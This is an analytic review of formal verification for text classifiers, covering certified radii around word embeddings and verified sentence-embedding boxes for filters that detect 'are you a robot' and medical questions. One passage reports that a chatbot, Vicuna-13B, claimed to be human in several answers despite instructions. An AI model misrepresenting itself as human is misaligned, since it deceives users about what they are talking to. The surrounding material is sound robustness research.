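A part-of-speech filter then removes replacements that don't fit the grammar, so a noun usually has to replace a noun. In the review "this is art paying homage to art", changing "art" to "graffiti" turned the prediction from positive to negative, which is clearly an error. But the filter doesn't check meaning. In another review, the prediction changed from positive to negative when "worst" replaced "many", and a reader might well have judged the changed review negative too.

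### Radii by embedding and dimension

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 networks on IMDB, SST, AG News and NEWS, a set of short news texts in seven classes. The networks were either three-layer CNNs or LSTMs with 256 hidden neurons. The first layer of each CNN slides 3 × 3 filters over the grid of words and embedding coordinates, as an image network does over pixels, although the coordinates of a word vector have no natural order.

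They compared GloVe, a version of GloVe trained on tweets, and small embeddings that they trained together with the classifier using the Keras library. The table gives the average certified radius for changing one word, as a percentage of the diameter.

| Embedding | Dimensions | IMDB radius (%) | IMDB accuracy (%) | SST radius (%) | SST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | 5 | 61 | 78.9 | 28 | 75.0 |
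| Keras | 10 | 67 | 78.8 | 14 | 75.6 |
| Keras | 25 | 25 | 78.0 | 2.3 | 75.7 |
| Keras | 50 | 5.6 | 78.0 | 0.4 | 81.1 |
| Keras | 100 | 3.1 | 77.8 | 0.2 | 81.8 |
| GloVe | 50 | 1.9 | 75.8 | 0.7 | 82.4 |
| GloVe | 100 | 1.3 | 78.3 | 0.3 | 83.3 |
| GloVe (tweets) | 25 | 3.4 | 73.9 | 1.3 | 76.3 |
| GloVe (tweets) | 50 | 2.0 | 75.2 | 0.8 | 82.6 |
| GloVe (tweets) | 100 | 1.8 | 77.0 | no bound | 82.3 |

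With the Keras embeddings, going from 5 to 100 dimensions shrinks the radius about 20-fold on IMDB and over 100-fold on SST. The GloVe radii start small and change much less. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that networks with more input dimensions are easier to fool, and they cite the tree search as confirmation. That evidence is thin because the search compared two sizes of the same embedding only on NEWS, where it found a successful single-word replacement in 96.5% of texts with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and in 89.7% with 100-dimensional ones. The experiments show a clear effect of dimension on certified radii, but not on replacements with real words.

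Counter-fitting, which moves synonyms together and antonyms apart, also helped mainly in low dimensions. On AG News, it raised the radius, measured as the largest change in any coordinate, from 0.026 to 0.088 for the 10-dimensional Keras embedding. For 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the radius rose only from 0.040 to 0.043, and for the tweet version it fell.

### Texts that survive any replacement

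For some IMDB reviews and low-dimensional Keras embeddings, the certified radius was larger than the diameter. The network then gives the same answer whatever the word is replaced with, including antonyms and ungrammatical words. If this holds for every word in a review, no single replacement can change the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues show examples but don't report how many such cases they found. These cases were probably not rare at 10 dimensions, because the diameter is less than one standard deviation above the average radius.

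This is the paper's strongest result, and it has no embedding gap because the ball covers every word in the vocabulary. But checking single-word replacements doesn't require a verifier. The paper cuts reviews to 100 words, and the vocabulary for the 10-dimensional embedding has 88,587 words, so running the small network about 8.9 million times would give an exact answer for any review, including those where the proof fails.

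A proof is more useful if it covers changes to several words at once, but the certified radius is then smaller. On AG News with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the radius was 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two, 0.013 for three and 0.008 for five. These values are close to the one-word radius divided by the number of words changed, as one would expect if each changed word can move the score about equally far.

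### The gap between the bounds

On SST with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the average lower bound was 0.7% of the diameter and the average upper bound was 64.6%. Much of this gap arises because La Malfa and colleagues used the whole diameter as a word's upper bound when the search found no successful replacement, which happened for 62.6% of the words. Their appendix gives the average distance for successful replacements alone, which is a fairer comparison. The distances below are straight-line distances in the rescaled space, where the diameter of every 50-dimensional embedding is 7.07.

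| Dataset and embedding (50 dimensions) | Certified radius | Distance to successful replacement | Words with a successful replacement (%) | Texts with one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 0.394 | 0.410 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| IMDB, GloVe | 0.133 | 0.390 | 5.1 | 39.7 |
| SST, Keras | 0.029 | 0.444 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| SST, GloVe | 0.053 | 0.385 | 37.4 | 81.1 |
| NEWS, GloVe | 0.013 | 0.405 | 34.0 | 96.5 |

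The gap is now a factor of about 7 for GloVe on SST and about 30 on NEWS. The two averages still cover different words, because the search succeeded only for some. The experiments don't show whether the remaining gap comes from loose bounds, from vectors near the text that change the answer but don't correspond to any word, or from closer replacements that the search missed.

The two SST rows show that ranking networks by certified radius can be misleading. The GloVe network has nearly twice the radius of the Keras network, but the search also found successful replacements for nearly twice as many of its words.

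Loose bounds may also partly explain why the LSTMs' certified radii were smallest for the first words of a text and grew towards the end, while the CNNs' radii showed no such trend. In the headline "arizona seeks to build its own mexico border fence", the radius rises from 0.06 for "arizona" to 0.19 for "fence". La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to the network, since an early word influences every later step. But the error in POPQORN's planes also builds up at every step, so an early word would get a smaller certified radius even if the network were equally robust to changes in every word. Ko and colleagues' results on handwritten digits fit this explanation. An attack needed a change about 13 times the certified radius for an LSTM with four steps, and about 32 times for one with fourteen.

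Later tools for recurrent networks were designed to reduce this error. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN replaces POPQORN's separate bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared terms, so a term that two neurons have in common can cancel when the network subtracts one from the other. Cert-RNN is also faster than POPQORN. Even so, zonotopes can certify only a small share of texts. In *RNN-Guard* (2023), which covers attacks on several words at once, they certified 6.80% of the samples in one dataset for a small LSTM, and a more precise shape called InterZono certified 14.81% in about the same time.

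### What a radius leaves open

A certified ball may contain no word except the original. The average radius for GloVe on SST was 0.053, which lets each of the 50 coordinates move by 0.75% of its range if the change is spread evenly. La Malfa and colleagues don't report how many other words their balls contained, but at that size there were probably few or none. If a ball contains no other words, certifying it doesn't show that the model is robust to any word substitution.

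A small radius also does not show that a network is easy to fool with real words, because the point where the answer first changes can be a vector that no text produces. For GloVe on IMDB, the radius was 1.9% of the diameter, but the search found no successful replacement for about 95% of the words.

A large radius is also hard to interpret because it depends on which words the embedding places close together. La Malfa and colleagues point out that an embedding trained for sentiment puts "good" near "better" and "nice", so a ball around "good" mostly covers words that should get the same answer. GloVe can put "good" close to "bad", because both often follow "the movie was". Even a small ball around "good" can then include "bad", and a classifier that gave the same answer throughout the ball would be wrong. They concede that for embeddings like GloVe, especially in many dimensions, a single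 distance is a poor measure of how much a replacement matters.

The Keras embeddings record little more than the sentiment of a word. This does not reduce accuracy on IMDB, because the task requires only sentiment. On AG News, which has four topics, the five-dimensional Keras embedding had the largest radius of the ordinary embeddings, 0.072, but an accuracy of 41.4%. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the radius was 0.040 and the accuracy 89.2%. A network that gave every story the same label would have an unlimited radius and an accuracy of about 25%.

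## Marabou, ERAN and αβ-CROWN on sentence embeddings

The balls that La Malfa and colleagues certified around word vectors probably contained few or no other words. Another approach is to write several versions of a sentence and then draw a region around all of their vectors. Casadio and colleagues built a Python library for this, ANTONIO, in 2023, and used it for a larger set of experiments in *NLP Verification*. In both, the verifier checks only the small ReLU classifier on top of the transformer.

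One proposal uses the classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot, sending sensitive questions to a simple rule-based program instead of the language model. Telling a language model to handle such questions itself worked poorly in tests. Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, was instructed to answer every question about its own nature with one fixed sentence, but at least five of its answers claimed that it was human. Its F1 score, which combines recall (the share of sensitive questions caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), was 55%, compared with 93% for a small trained classifier.

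The filter has two tasks. The first is to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. It uses R-U-A-Robot, a set of 6,800 sentences, half of which ask this question. The positive half includes 680 unclear cases, which Casadio and colleagues counted as positive as a precaution. The second task is to detect medical questions so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. It uses 2,917 questions from Reddit, of which 1,417 are medical. In both tasks a false alarm is a nuisance, but missing a question could break a disclosure law or harm someone, so Casadio and colleagues verify regions only for the positive class.

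### From a sentence to a box

Programs first generate rewordings of each positive sentence. Character-level changes are single typing errors, such as "Are yovu a robot?" or "Are you a rboot?". Word-level changes delete, repeat or reorder words, negate a verb, or change its tense or number, as in "Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?". For sentence-level changes, Casadio and colleagues used Polyjuice, a rewriting model based on GPT-2, and later Vicuna, prompted for five rephrasings. The method assumes that every rewording keeps the class of the original, although human raters found some that did not.

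Sentence-BERT, a transformer trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, converts each version into 384 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and the experiments keep 30 of them. This makes verification easier. It also widens what a proof covers, because the classifier receives only those 30 numbers. A proof therefore holds for any sentence whose 30 numbers fall inside the region, whatever its values in the other 354 directions.

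Casadio and colleagues also rotate the vectors, which helps boxes fit data that lie along a diagonal. For example, the smallest upright box around the points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) measures 3 by 3 and has an area of 9. After a 45-degree rotation, the points fit in a box about 4.24 long and 1.41 wide, with an area of 6. To find the rotation, they write the vectors as the rows of a matrix X and compute its singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the main directions of the data, and multiplying X by V makes those directions the new axes.

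It is unclear how much the rotation helps. ANTONIO rotates the whole dataset before drawing any boxes, so the new axes fit the overall spread of the sentences and may not fit the rewordings of a single one. PCA also aligns data with their main directions, so if both steps use the same sentences, the separate rotation changes very little. Casadio and colleagues conclude from a later comparison that the rotation is effective, but that comparison includes no unrotated boxes.

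The last step is to draw a box around the original sentence and its rewordings, as Jia and colleagues did around the synonyms of a single word. Casadio and colleagues call such a box a semantic subspace. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level rewordings give seven points inside one box.

The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the seven vectors, would fit more tightly. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because computing the hull of p points in m dimensions takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps, or about 5 × 10¹² for seven points in 30 dimensions. But those steps are for finding the hull's flat faces, which a verifier doesn't always need. For example, Huang and colleagues' simplex bounds only require running the corners through the first layer.

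The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs, with fewer than half as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network. ANTONIO saves the network and the boxes in the verifier competition's file formats, so any competing tool can check them. ANTONIO's developers later contributed a benchmark to the competition.

### The trade-off between proofs and coverage

Verifiability is the percentage of regions on which the verifier proves that the classifier gives the right class everywhere. It can reach 100% even if the regions contain no text apart from the original sentences. To measure whether they contain more, Casadio and colleagues introduced generalisability:

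generalisability = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|

Here V is a test set of embedded rewordings and S₁ to Sₗ are the regions. If 50 of 200 test rewordings fall inside at least one region, generalisability is 25%.

The first experiments used ordinary ε-cubes around the positive sentences. Each side of a cube is 2ε long, so in 30 dimensions a cube with ε = 0.05 has a volume of 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰, and one with ε = 0.005 has a volume of 10⁻⁶⁰. The first verifier was ERAN, an incomplete tool that combines DeepPoly's bounds with constraints on groups of neurons. The test set had 144,500 rewordings for R-U-A-Robot and 11,209 for the medical data.

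| Cubes | Dataset | Generalisability (%) | Verifiability with ERAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 | R-U-A-Robot | 1.95 | 88.67 |
| ε = 0.005 | Medical | 0.09 | 97.86 |
| ε = 0.05 | R-U-A-Robot | 38.47 | 0.00 |
| ε = 0.05 | Medical | 28.49 | 5.00 |

ERAN proved nearly all of the small medical cubes, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings. The larger cubes contain many more rewordings, but ERAN could prove almost none of these cubes. The paper's text gives the larger cubes a generalisability of up to 48%, a figure Casadio and colleagues kept in the 2025 journal version. Their results table gives 38.47%, and the 48% seems to belong to a different set of boxes, described below.

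Even larger regions did not help. Casadio and colleagues drew one box around all the positive sentences, then shrank it until it contained no negative ones. To exclude a negative sentence, the algorithm moves one side of the box just past it, using the side that cuts off the fewest positive sentences. The final box contained 50.91% of the R-U-A-Robot rewordings and 37.13% of the medical ones, but ERAN could not verify it for either dataset. When they grouped the sentences into 250 clusters and drew a box around each, ERAN verified 0.41% of the boxes for R-U-A-Robot and 4.08% for the medical data.

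ERAN's loose bounds make the trade-off between verifiability and generalisability look steeper than it is. For the same medical classifier and the same cubes with ε = 0.05, Marabou proved 37.96% of the cubes and ERAN proved 5.00%. The cubes' generalisability doesn't depend on the verifier, so a better verifier raises verifiability without lowering generalisability. On R-U-A-Robot, even Marabou proved only 1.79% of the cubes. The cubes are the same size in both datasets, so the R-U-A-Robot classifier's decision boundary probably lies closer to the sentence embeddings.

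### Does the shape matter, or only the size?

Semantic subspaces did better than cubes on both measures. For a classifier with ordinary training, the table compares cubes of ε = 0.05 with the boxes that contained the most rewordings in each dataset.

| Region | Dataset | Average volume | Generalisability (%) | ERAN (%) | Marabou (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | R-U-A-Robot | 1.00 × 10⁻³⁰ | 38.47 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
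| Word-level boxes | R-U-A-Robot | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 47.67 | 1.80 | 11.69 |
| Cubes | Medical | 1.00 × 10⁻³⁰ | 28.49 | 5.00 | 37.96 |
| Polyjuice boxes | Medical | 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸ | 28.74 | 50.09 | 61.57 |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that shape matters as well as size, because the boxes are easier to verify than cubes of similar or smaller volume. This is plausible, since a box can be narrow in directions where the classifier's score changes quickly and wide where it barely changes, while a cube is equally wide in all of them.

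But average volume is a poor guide to size in 30 dimensions. A box that is 20% wider than another in every dimension has 237 times its volume, so a few large boxes can determine the average. Suppose one box in 200 had sides of 0.12 and the rest had sides of 0.08. The average volume would be about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁰, more than the cube's, even though 199 of the 200 boxes would be smaller than the cube. If most semantic subspaces are smaller than the cubes, this alone could make them easier to verify. Comparing the boxes one by one, or by their typical width, would distinguish between the two explanations.

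The gain in generalisability also varies between datasets. It is 9.2 points on R-U-A-Robot, but on the medical data the Polyjuice boxes contain only 28 more rewordings than the cubes (3,222 against 3,194).

The generalisability figures in this experiment include every box, whether or not a verifier proved it. Casadio and colleagues call it encouraging that verified boxes filling a tiny fraction of the embedding space contain up to 47.67% of new sentences, but Marabou had proved only 11.69% of those boxes for this classifier. The tiny fraction is also unremarkable, because almost all of the space is empty. The word-level boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the box around the whole dataset, and the plain cubes fill about 5 × 10⁻²³ percent and still contain 38.47% of the rewordings.

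### Training inside the boxes

As with IBP, the results depend heavily on how the network was trained. Casadio and colleagues compared data augmentation, which adds the rewordings to the training set, with adversarial training, which uses them only to define the region in which it searches for damaging points.

The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. It starts at a sentence's vector and repeatedly applies

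x(t+1) = proj_S [x(t) + γ · sign(∇L)],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each step moves every coordinate in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection proj_S then moves any point that has left the region S back into it. In the usual version, S is an ε-cube and γ is a single step size. Here S is a semantic subspace and γ has a separate value for each dimension, because the box may be wide in one and narrow in another. Unlike the certified training of Jia and Huang and their colleagues, this method computes no bound on the worst case, so it can miss the worst point.

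The table gives the percentage of boxes that Marabou proved. The repetition boxes enclose versions of a sentence with one doubled letter.

| Training | R-U-A-Robot, word-level boxes | R-U-A-Robot, repetition boxes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes | Medical, repetition boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69 | 9.46 | 61.57 | 66.83 |
| Augmentation with typing errors | 13.90 | 15.50 | 49.65 | 42.47 |
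| Augmentation with word changes (R-U-A-Robot) or Polyjuice (medical) | 11.30 | 8.84 | 38.22 | 44.22 |
| Adversarial, in ε-cubes of 0.05 | 41.93 | 32.83 | 66.22 | 80.21 |
| Adversarial, in typing-error boxes | 41.93 | 45.87 | 76.58 | 77.98 |
| Adversarial, in word-level or Polyjuice boxes | 45.12 | 37.45 | 82.24 | 83.48 |

The best results in the experiment were 45.87% for R-U-A-Robot and 83.48% for the medical data, both with adversarial training. This training reduced accuracy only slightly. On unaltered test sentences, the R-U-A-Robot classifier's accuracy fell from 93.57% to between 92.2% and 92.5%, and the medical classifier's stayed between 93.5% and 95.1%. Certified training lowered the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN by eight points, although it had to handle changes to every word of a review.

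Data augmentation lowered verifiability for every type of semantic subspace on the medical data, by up to 30 points. Casadio and colleagues write that it generally lowers verifiability. On R-U-A-Robot, however, augmentation with typing errors slightly raised verifiability with Marabou for every type of semantic subspace. Augmentation is a weak substitute for adversarial training because it corrects the network only at the added points, while a proof must also hold at every point between them.

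They also conclude that knowledge of the rewordings was the key to successful training. The evidence for this is mixed. Training in plain cubes, which uses no rewordings, produced 30 of the 33 points gained on the word-level boxes and 13 of the 17 gained on the medical repetition boxes. But the cube-trained classifier scored 16 points below the best classifier on the Polyjuice boxes, and 8 to 13 points below the best on every type of typing-error box for R-U-A-Robot. With ERAN as the verifier, the medical classifier trained in cubes had the highest verifiability of all the robustly trained classifiers on every type of region.

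### Comparing the verifiers

Casadio and colleagues also ran several tools on their best combination, the medical classifier trained adversarially in Polyjuice boxes. They added αβ-CROWN and CORA, an incomplete verifier that can propagate zonotopes as well as boxes. All the boxes were rotated.

| Verifier | Region | Verifiability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | Boxes | 88.41 |
| Marabou | Boxes | 82.24 |
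| ERAN | Boxes | 57.36 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73 |
| CORA | Boxes | 29.10 |

In this comparison, αβ-CROWN verifies about 60 more of the 989 boxes than Marabou, a gap of about six percentage points, although Casadio and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that Marabou achieves higher verifiability. Both tools are complete, so with unlimited time and exact arithmetic they would agree on every box. The gap therefore most likely comes from queries that Marabou did not finish in time. Some of the other Marabou figures in this section may be too low for the same reason.

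The classifier gives the right answer everywhere in at least 88.41% of the boxes, so ERAN failed on at least 31% of them only because its bounds were too loose. The comparison lists only successful proofs, so the remaining 11.59% of boxes could contain counterexamples, or their queries could have run out of time.

For CORA, replacing boxes with zonotopes nearly doubled the number of proofs. Casadio and colleagues expect that Marabou and αβ-CROWN would also benefit if they supported zonotopes. But a small change to the network might be enough. A zonotope is the set of points

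x = c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ, with every λ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the g's are its directions. The λs themselves form an ordinary box. If a linear layer that computes x from the λs is added in front of the classifier, a query about a zonotope becomes a query about a box, which all of these tools accept. The same method would let each sentence's box have its own rotation. With many directions the network would have more inputs, so the queries might take longer.

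### Mixed rewordings and larger encoders

In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues drew each box around a sentence and up to 16 variants of it: five with typing errors, six with word changes and up to five written by Vicuna. Besides the 22-million-parameter Sentence-BERT model, they tried two larger encoders, S-GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used Marabou as the verifier throughout.

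These boxes were harder to verify. With Sentence-BERT and adversarial training, Marabou proved 15.92% of them on R-U-A-Robot and 70.61% on the medical data. The share verified was lower with both S-GPT encoders. With ordinary training, it was about 0.3% on R-U-A-Robot and 11% to 13.5% on the medical data for S-GPT, compared with 2.56% and 58.71% for Sentence-BERT.

Casadio and colleagues connect the greater difficulty of verifying the S-GPT boxes to their volume, which is 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger. Much of that difference may come only from the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by 60 would enlarge a 30-dimensional box by 53 orders of magnitude, but the box would contain exactly the same sentences, and a classifier with correspondingly smaller weights would be just as easy to verify. Volume therefore can't explain the difficulty unless the vectors have the same scale.

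Because every region belongs to the positive class, a classifier that labelled every sentence positive would also score 100% on verifiability. Adversarial training inside positive regions pushes the network towards labelling more sentences positive. On R-U-A-Robot with Sentence-BERT, it raised recall from 91.29% to 98.63% but lowered precision from 95.68% to 84.97%. If the test set is evenly split between the classes, like the full dataset, the false alarm rate on questions outside the positive class rose from about 4% to about 17%. With the largest encoder, the adversarially trained classifier had a recall of 99.80% and a precision of 60.18%. On the same assumption, that means false alarms on about two thirds of those questions, which would make the chatbot tiresome to use. On the medical data with Sentence-BERT, precision fell by only two points, so the gain in verifiability there is more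 convincing.

### Is generalisability flattered by its test set?

Generalisability is meant to estimate how many unseen sentences a region contains, but the test sentences are rewordings of the training sentences that the boxes enclose, and the same programs produced them.

In the first set of experiments, the R-U-A-Robot test used eleven kinds of rewording, including the six word-level changes used to build the word-level boxes. Many test rewordings may therefore be exact copies of sentences used to build a box. Deleting one word from "Are you a robot?" can produce only four results, and changing the tense of its verb usually produces one. A copy always falls inside the box it was used to build, even if that box would contain no new rewordings.

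A rough calculation suggests that copies matter. If a box is drawn around seven vectors from the same source, an eighth vector from that source has a 3/4 probability of falling within the box's range in any one dimension. If the 30 dimensions were independent, it would fall inside the box with a probability of 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. The measured figure for the word-level boxes is 47.67%. Copies probably account for part of the difference, but the dimensions are surely not independent, typing errors may move a sentence less than word changes do, and boxes around similar questions can contain each other's rewordings.

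The medical results also suggest this, though only weakly, because the two datasets differ in other ways too. According to the paper, Polyjuice was only one of twelve kinds of rewording in the medical test, so most of the test sentences differed in kind from those used to build the boxes. In that test, the boxes' advantage over plain cubes almost disappeared, although the boxes' average volume was 200 times larger.

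The evidence is much stronger for the second set of experiments. The test sets contain 44,013 rewordings for R-U-A-Robot and 15,530 for the medical data. These are exactly the numbers of typing errors, word changes and Vicuna rephrasings that Casadio and colleagues generated for the positive sentences, and they use the same notation for the test sentences and for those that built the boxes. If the two sets are the same, each box contains all of its own test sentences. Generalisability, which here counts only proved boxes, would then be close to verifiability. The results for Sentence-BERT match this closely:

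| Dataset | Training | Verifiability (%) | Generalisability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Ordinary | 2.56 | 2.85 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Adversarial | 15.92 | 19.00 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Adversarial, filtered rewordings | 21.89 | 21.65 |
| Medical | Ordinary | 58.71 | 58.82 |
| Medical | Adversarial | 70.61 | 70.05 |
| Medical | Adversarial, filtered rewordings | 73.47 | 70.60 |

For the filtered rows, Casadio and colleagues dropped every rewording whose vector had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's, and drew smaller boxes around the rest. The filter kept 14,943 of the 15,530 medical rewordings, or 96.2%, but the test set still contained all 15,530. If proved boxes contained only the rewordings used to build them, generalisability would be about 96.2% of 73.47%, which is 70.7%. The measured value was 70.60%. The same calculation for R-U-A-Robot gives 18.9%, a little below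 the measured 21.65%, as one would expect if similar questions fall inside each other's boxes.

This also explains why filtering raised generalisability even though it made the boxes smaller. Casadio and colleagues found this unexpected and attribute it to the boxes' more precise shape. A simpler explanation is that Marabou verified more of the boxes once they were smaller, so more of the rewordings used to build them counted towards generalisability.

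Running the classifier on each of these sentences would show as much as a proof does. A proof's value depends on the unlisted sentences it covers, and this test hardly measures how many of those the boxes contain. A fairer test would use rewordings from a different source, for example by building the boxes from word changes and testing them on Vicuna's rephrasings. It would be fairer still to count how many of the positive held-out test questions in both datasets fall inside a proved box.

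## What a verified region says about sentences

A proof over a semantic subspace shows that the classifier gives every vector in the box the same label. Whoever drew the box assumed that this label is correct for every sentence whose embedding falls inside it. The verifier can't check that assumption, because its only inputs are the network, the box and the label.

Casadio and colleagues give an example from R-U-A-Robot. The sentence "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" belongs to the positive class because it is a question about whether the chatbot is human. Vicuna reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If both sentences lie in the same box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly assign the second one to the positive class.

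The proof is still correct. But a classifier that gave the two questions different labels would fail the check, so training a classifier to pass it on this box means training it to mislabel one of them.

### Where the specification can go wrong

People can often judge whether a specification is the right one, which no verifier can do. An engineer can read the ACAS Xu query about an aircraft dead ahead and decide whether "clear of conflict" would be a bad answer. Nobody can read 30 lower and 30 upper limits on an embedding that way, or list all the sentences that fall between them. Casadio and colleagues argue that the specification is more likely to be wrong for text than in many other areas of verification, and that researchers working on text largely ignore this.

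Their specification depends on two assumptions: that the embedding places sentences with similar meanings close together and those with different meanings far apart, and that the programs that reword a sentence preserve its label.

An embedding failure can put a sentence that nobody generated inside the box, while a failed rewording means the box contains a wrong sentence from the start. A better embedding may make the second problem worse, because it would place the wrong sentence further from the original. The box would then have to expand to include it and would cover more of the space between them.

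Casadio and colleagues think a perfect embedding is impossible, because no program can compute similarity of meaning in general. But a filter doesn't need a perfect embedding, since its boxes only have to exclude sentences with the wrong answer to one yes-or-no question.

### Do rewordings keep their label?

To test the second assumption, two annotators compared 290 rewordings with their originals, 160 from R-U-A-Robot and 130 from the medical data. The sample had ten examples of each kind of typing error and word change, plus 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings per dataset. The annotators scored how similar the meanings were from 1 to 4 and judged whether the positive label was right for the reworded sentence. In the table, "similar" means a score of 3 or 4, and "rule-based" covers typing errors and word changes.

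| Rewordings | Annotator | Label right (%) | Label wrong (%) | Unsure (%) | Similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, rule-based | 1 | 88.2 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 86.4 |
| R-U-A-Robot, rule-based | 2 | 85.5 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 83.6 |
| R-U-A-Robot, Vicuna | 1 | 78.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 74.0 |
| R-U-A-Robot, Vicuna | 2 | 70.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 76.0 |
| Medical, rule-based | 1 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 96.3 |
| Medical, rule-based | 2 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 80.0 |
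| Medical, Vicuna | 1 | 88.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 74.0 |
| Medical, Vicuna | 2 | 74.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 70.0 |

Vicuna's rewordings were about equally similar to their originals in both datasets, but the annotators found many more wrong labels on R-U-A-Robot. This is probably because "medical question" is a broad class. Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!", which is a poor rewording but still about hair loss. Changing one pronoun can change the label of a question about the chatbot's identity. In one pair, the original asked whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and the rewording asked whether it would "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meanings as similar and the label as changed.

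Negation can also change a label. Casadio and colleagues left it out of the medical rewordings because it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had lost their label. The intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.29 for labels, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.39. The coefficient probably overstates the disagreement because it treats answers as quantities. The annotators entered 1 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 3 for "unsure", so "unsure" counts as further from "yes" than "no" does. Each annotator accepted the label for at least 84% of all pairs, and both must have accepted it for at least 71%. Still, their answers don't reliably identify which rewordings to remove.

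Even a modest error rate can affect many boxes, because each box encloses several rewordings. Vicuna supplied about four per sentence on R-U-A-Robot. If each had an independent 20% to 24% chance of a wrong label, between 59% and 67% of the boxes would contain at least one mislabeled rewording. Bad rewordings probably cluster around certain originals, which would lower that figure, but even if all four were always mislabeled together, 20% to 24% of the boxes would be affected. These numbers are rough because the sample of 50 is small.

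Wrong sentences may also partly explain why Marabou verified only 16% of these boxes on R-U-A-Robot after adversarial training, compared with 71% on the medical data. Marabou can't verify a box if the classifier correctly rejects any sentence in it.

### Filtering rewordings by angle

Human ratings take too long for tens of thousands of sentences, so Casadio and colleagues also tried an automatic filter. It computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and the rewording:

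cosine similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter keeps rewordings with a cosine above 0.6, which means an angle of less than about 53 degrees. The table shows the percentage of rewordings of positive sentences that the filter kept with each encoder.

| Dataset and rewordings | Sentence-BERT | S-GPT, 1.3 billion | S-GPT, 2.7 billion |
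|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, typing errors | 87.84 | 98.06 | 98.05 |
| R-U-A-Robot, word changes | 99.24 | 98.75 | 98.69 |
| R-U-A-Robot, Vicuna | 67.00 | 79.17 | 82.01 |
| Medical, typing errors | 96.12 | 99.37 | 99.29 |
| Medical, word changes | 99.56 | 99.58 | 99.71 |
| Medical, Vicuna | 92.07 | 90.71 | 92.65 |

The share of Vicuna sentences kept on R-U-A-Robot differs by 15 points between encoders, even though the sentences are the same. Casadio and colleagues take this as a sign that the embeddings may not place similar sentences close together. But the encoders may only differ in scale, so that a threshold of 0.6 is strict for one and lenient for another. Comparing how the encoders rank the same rewordings would distinguish these explanations.

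A more basic problem is that the filter checks rewordings with the same embedding that is in doubt. With Sentence-BERT, it discards 12% of the typing errors in R-U-A-Robot. A single typing error rarely changes a question's meaning, so in most of these cases the embedding has probably placed a harmless misspelling too far from the original question. Discarding the misspelling makes the box smaller and easier to verify, but the box may then no longer cover it, which would leave a user who makes that error without a guarantee.

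The filter also doesn't clearly agree with people. It kept about 92% of Vicuna's medical rewordings, although the annotators found 74% and 70% of them similar in meaning. On R-U-A-Robot with Sentence-BERT, it was stricter than the annotators, keeping 67% where they found 74% and 76% similar. These are only totals, and Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the filter removes the truly dissimilar sentences. Computing the cosine similarity for the 290 rated pairs would have given at least a first answer.

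Another result looks like a data error. The filter kept about 99% of the word changes to positive R-U-A-Robot sentences but only 12.5% to 12.9% of the same kinds of change to negative ones. The effect of deleting or repeating a word shouldn't depend that much on the class. The three encoders also agree almost exactly here, although they differ widely on Vicuna's sentences. Perhaps the program compared these rewordings with the wrong originals.

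Casadio and colleagues also used ROUGE-N to measure how many single words, word pairs and word triples each Vicuna rewording shares with its original. For R-U-A-Robot, they report that 50% of the single words, 56% of the pairs and 51% of the triples in unfiltered rewordings also occur in the original. After filtering with Sentence-BERT, the figures are 57%, 34% and 21%. They suggest that the filter removes rewordings that copy long stretches of the original and then add invented content.

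But the unfiltered numbers can hardly be right as labelled. A shared pair requires both of its words to match, so apart from rare cases with repeated words, the share of matching pairs can't exceed the share of matching words. The numbers make sense if the rows and columns were swapped in the unfiltered columns. In that case, filtering raised the overlap from 50% to 57% for single words and from 28% to 34% for pairs. The filter would then favour rewordings that stay close to the original wording, which are the least useful ones to cover with a box.

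### Counting intruders

To measure how often wrong sentences end up in a region, Casadio and colleagues introduced the embedding error:

embedding error = (number of regions that contain at least one vector from V) / (total number of regions)

Here V is a set of embedded sentences from outside the regions' class. If three of 200 boxes for the positive class contain at least one negative sentence, the embedding error is 1.5%, no matter how many negative sentences each of those boxes contains.

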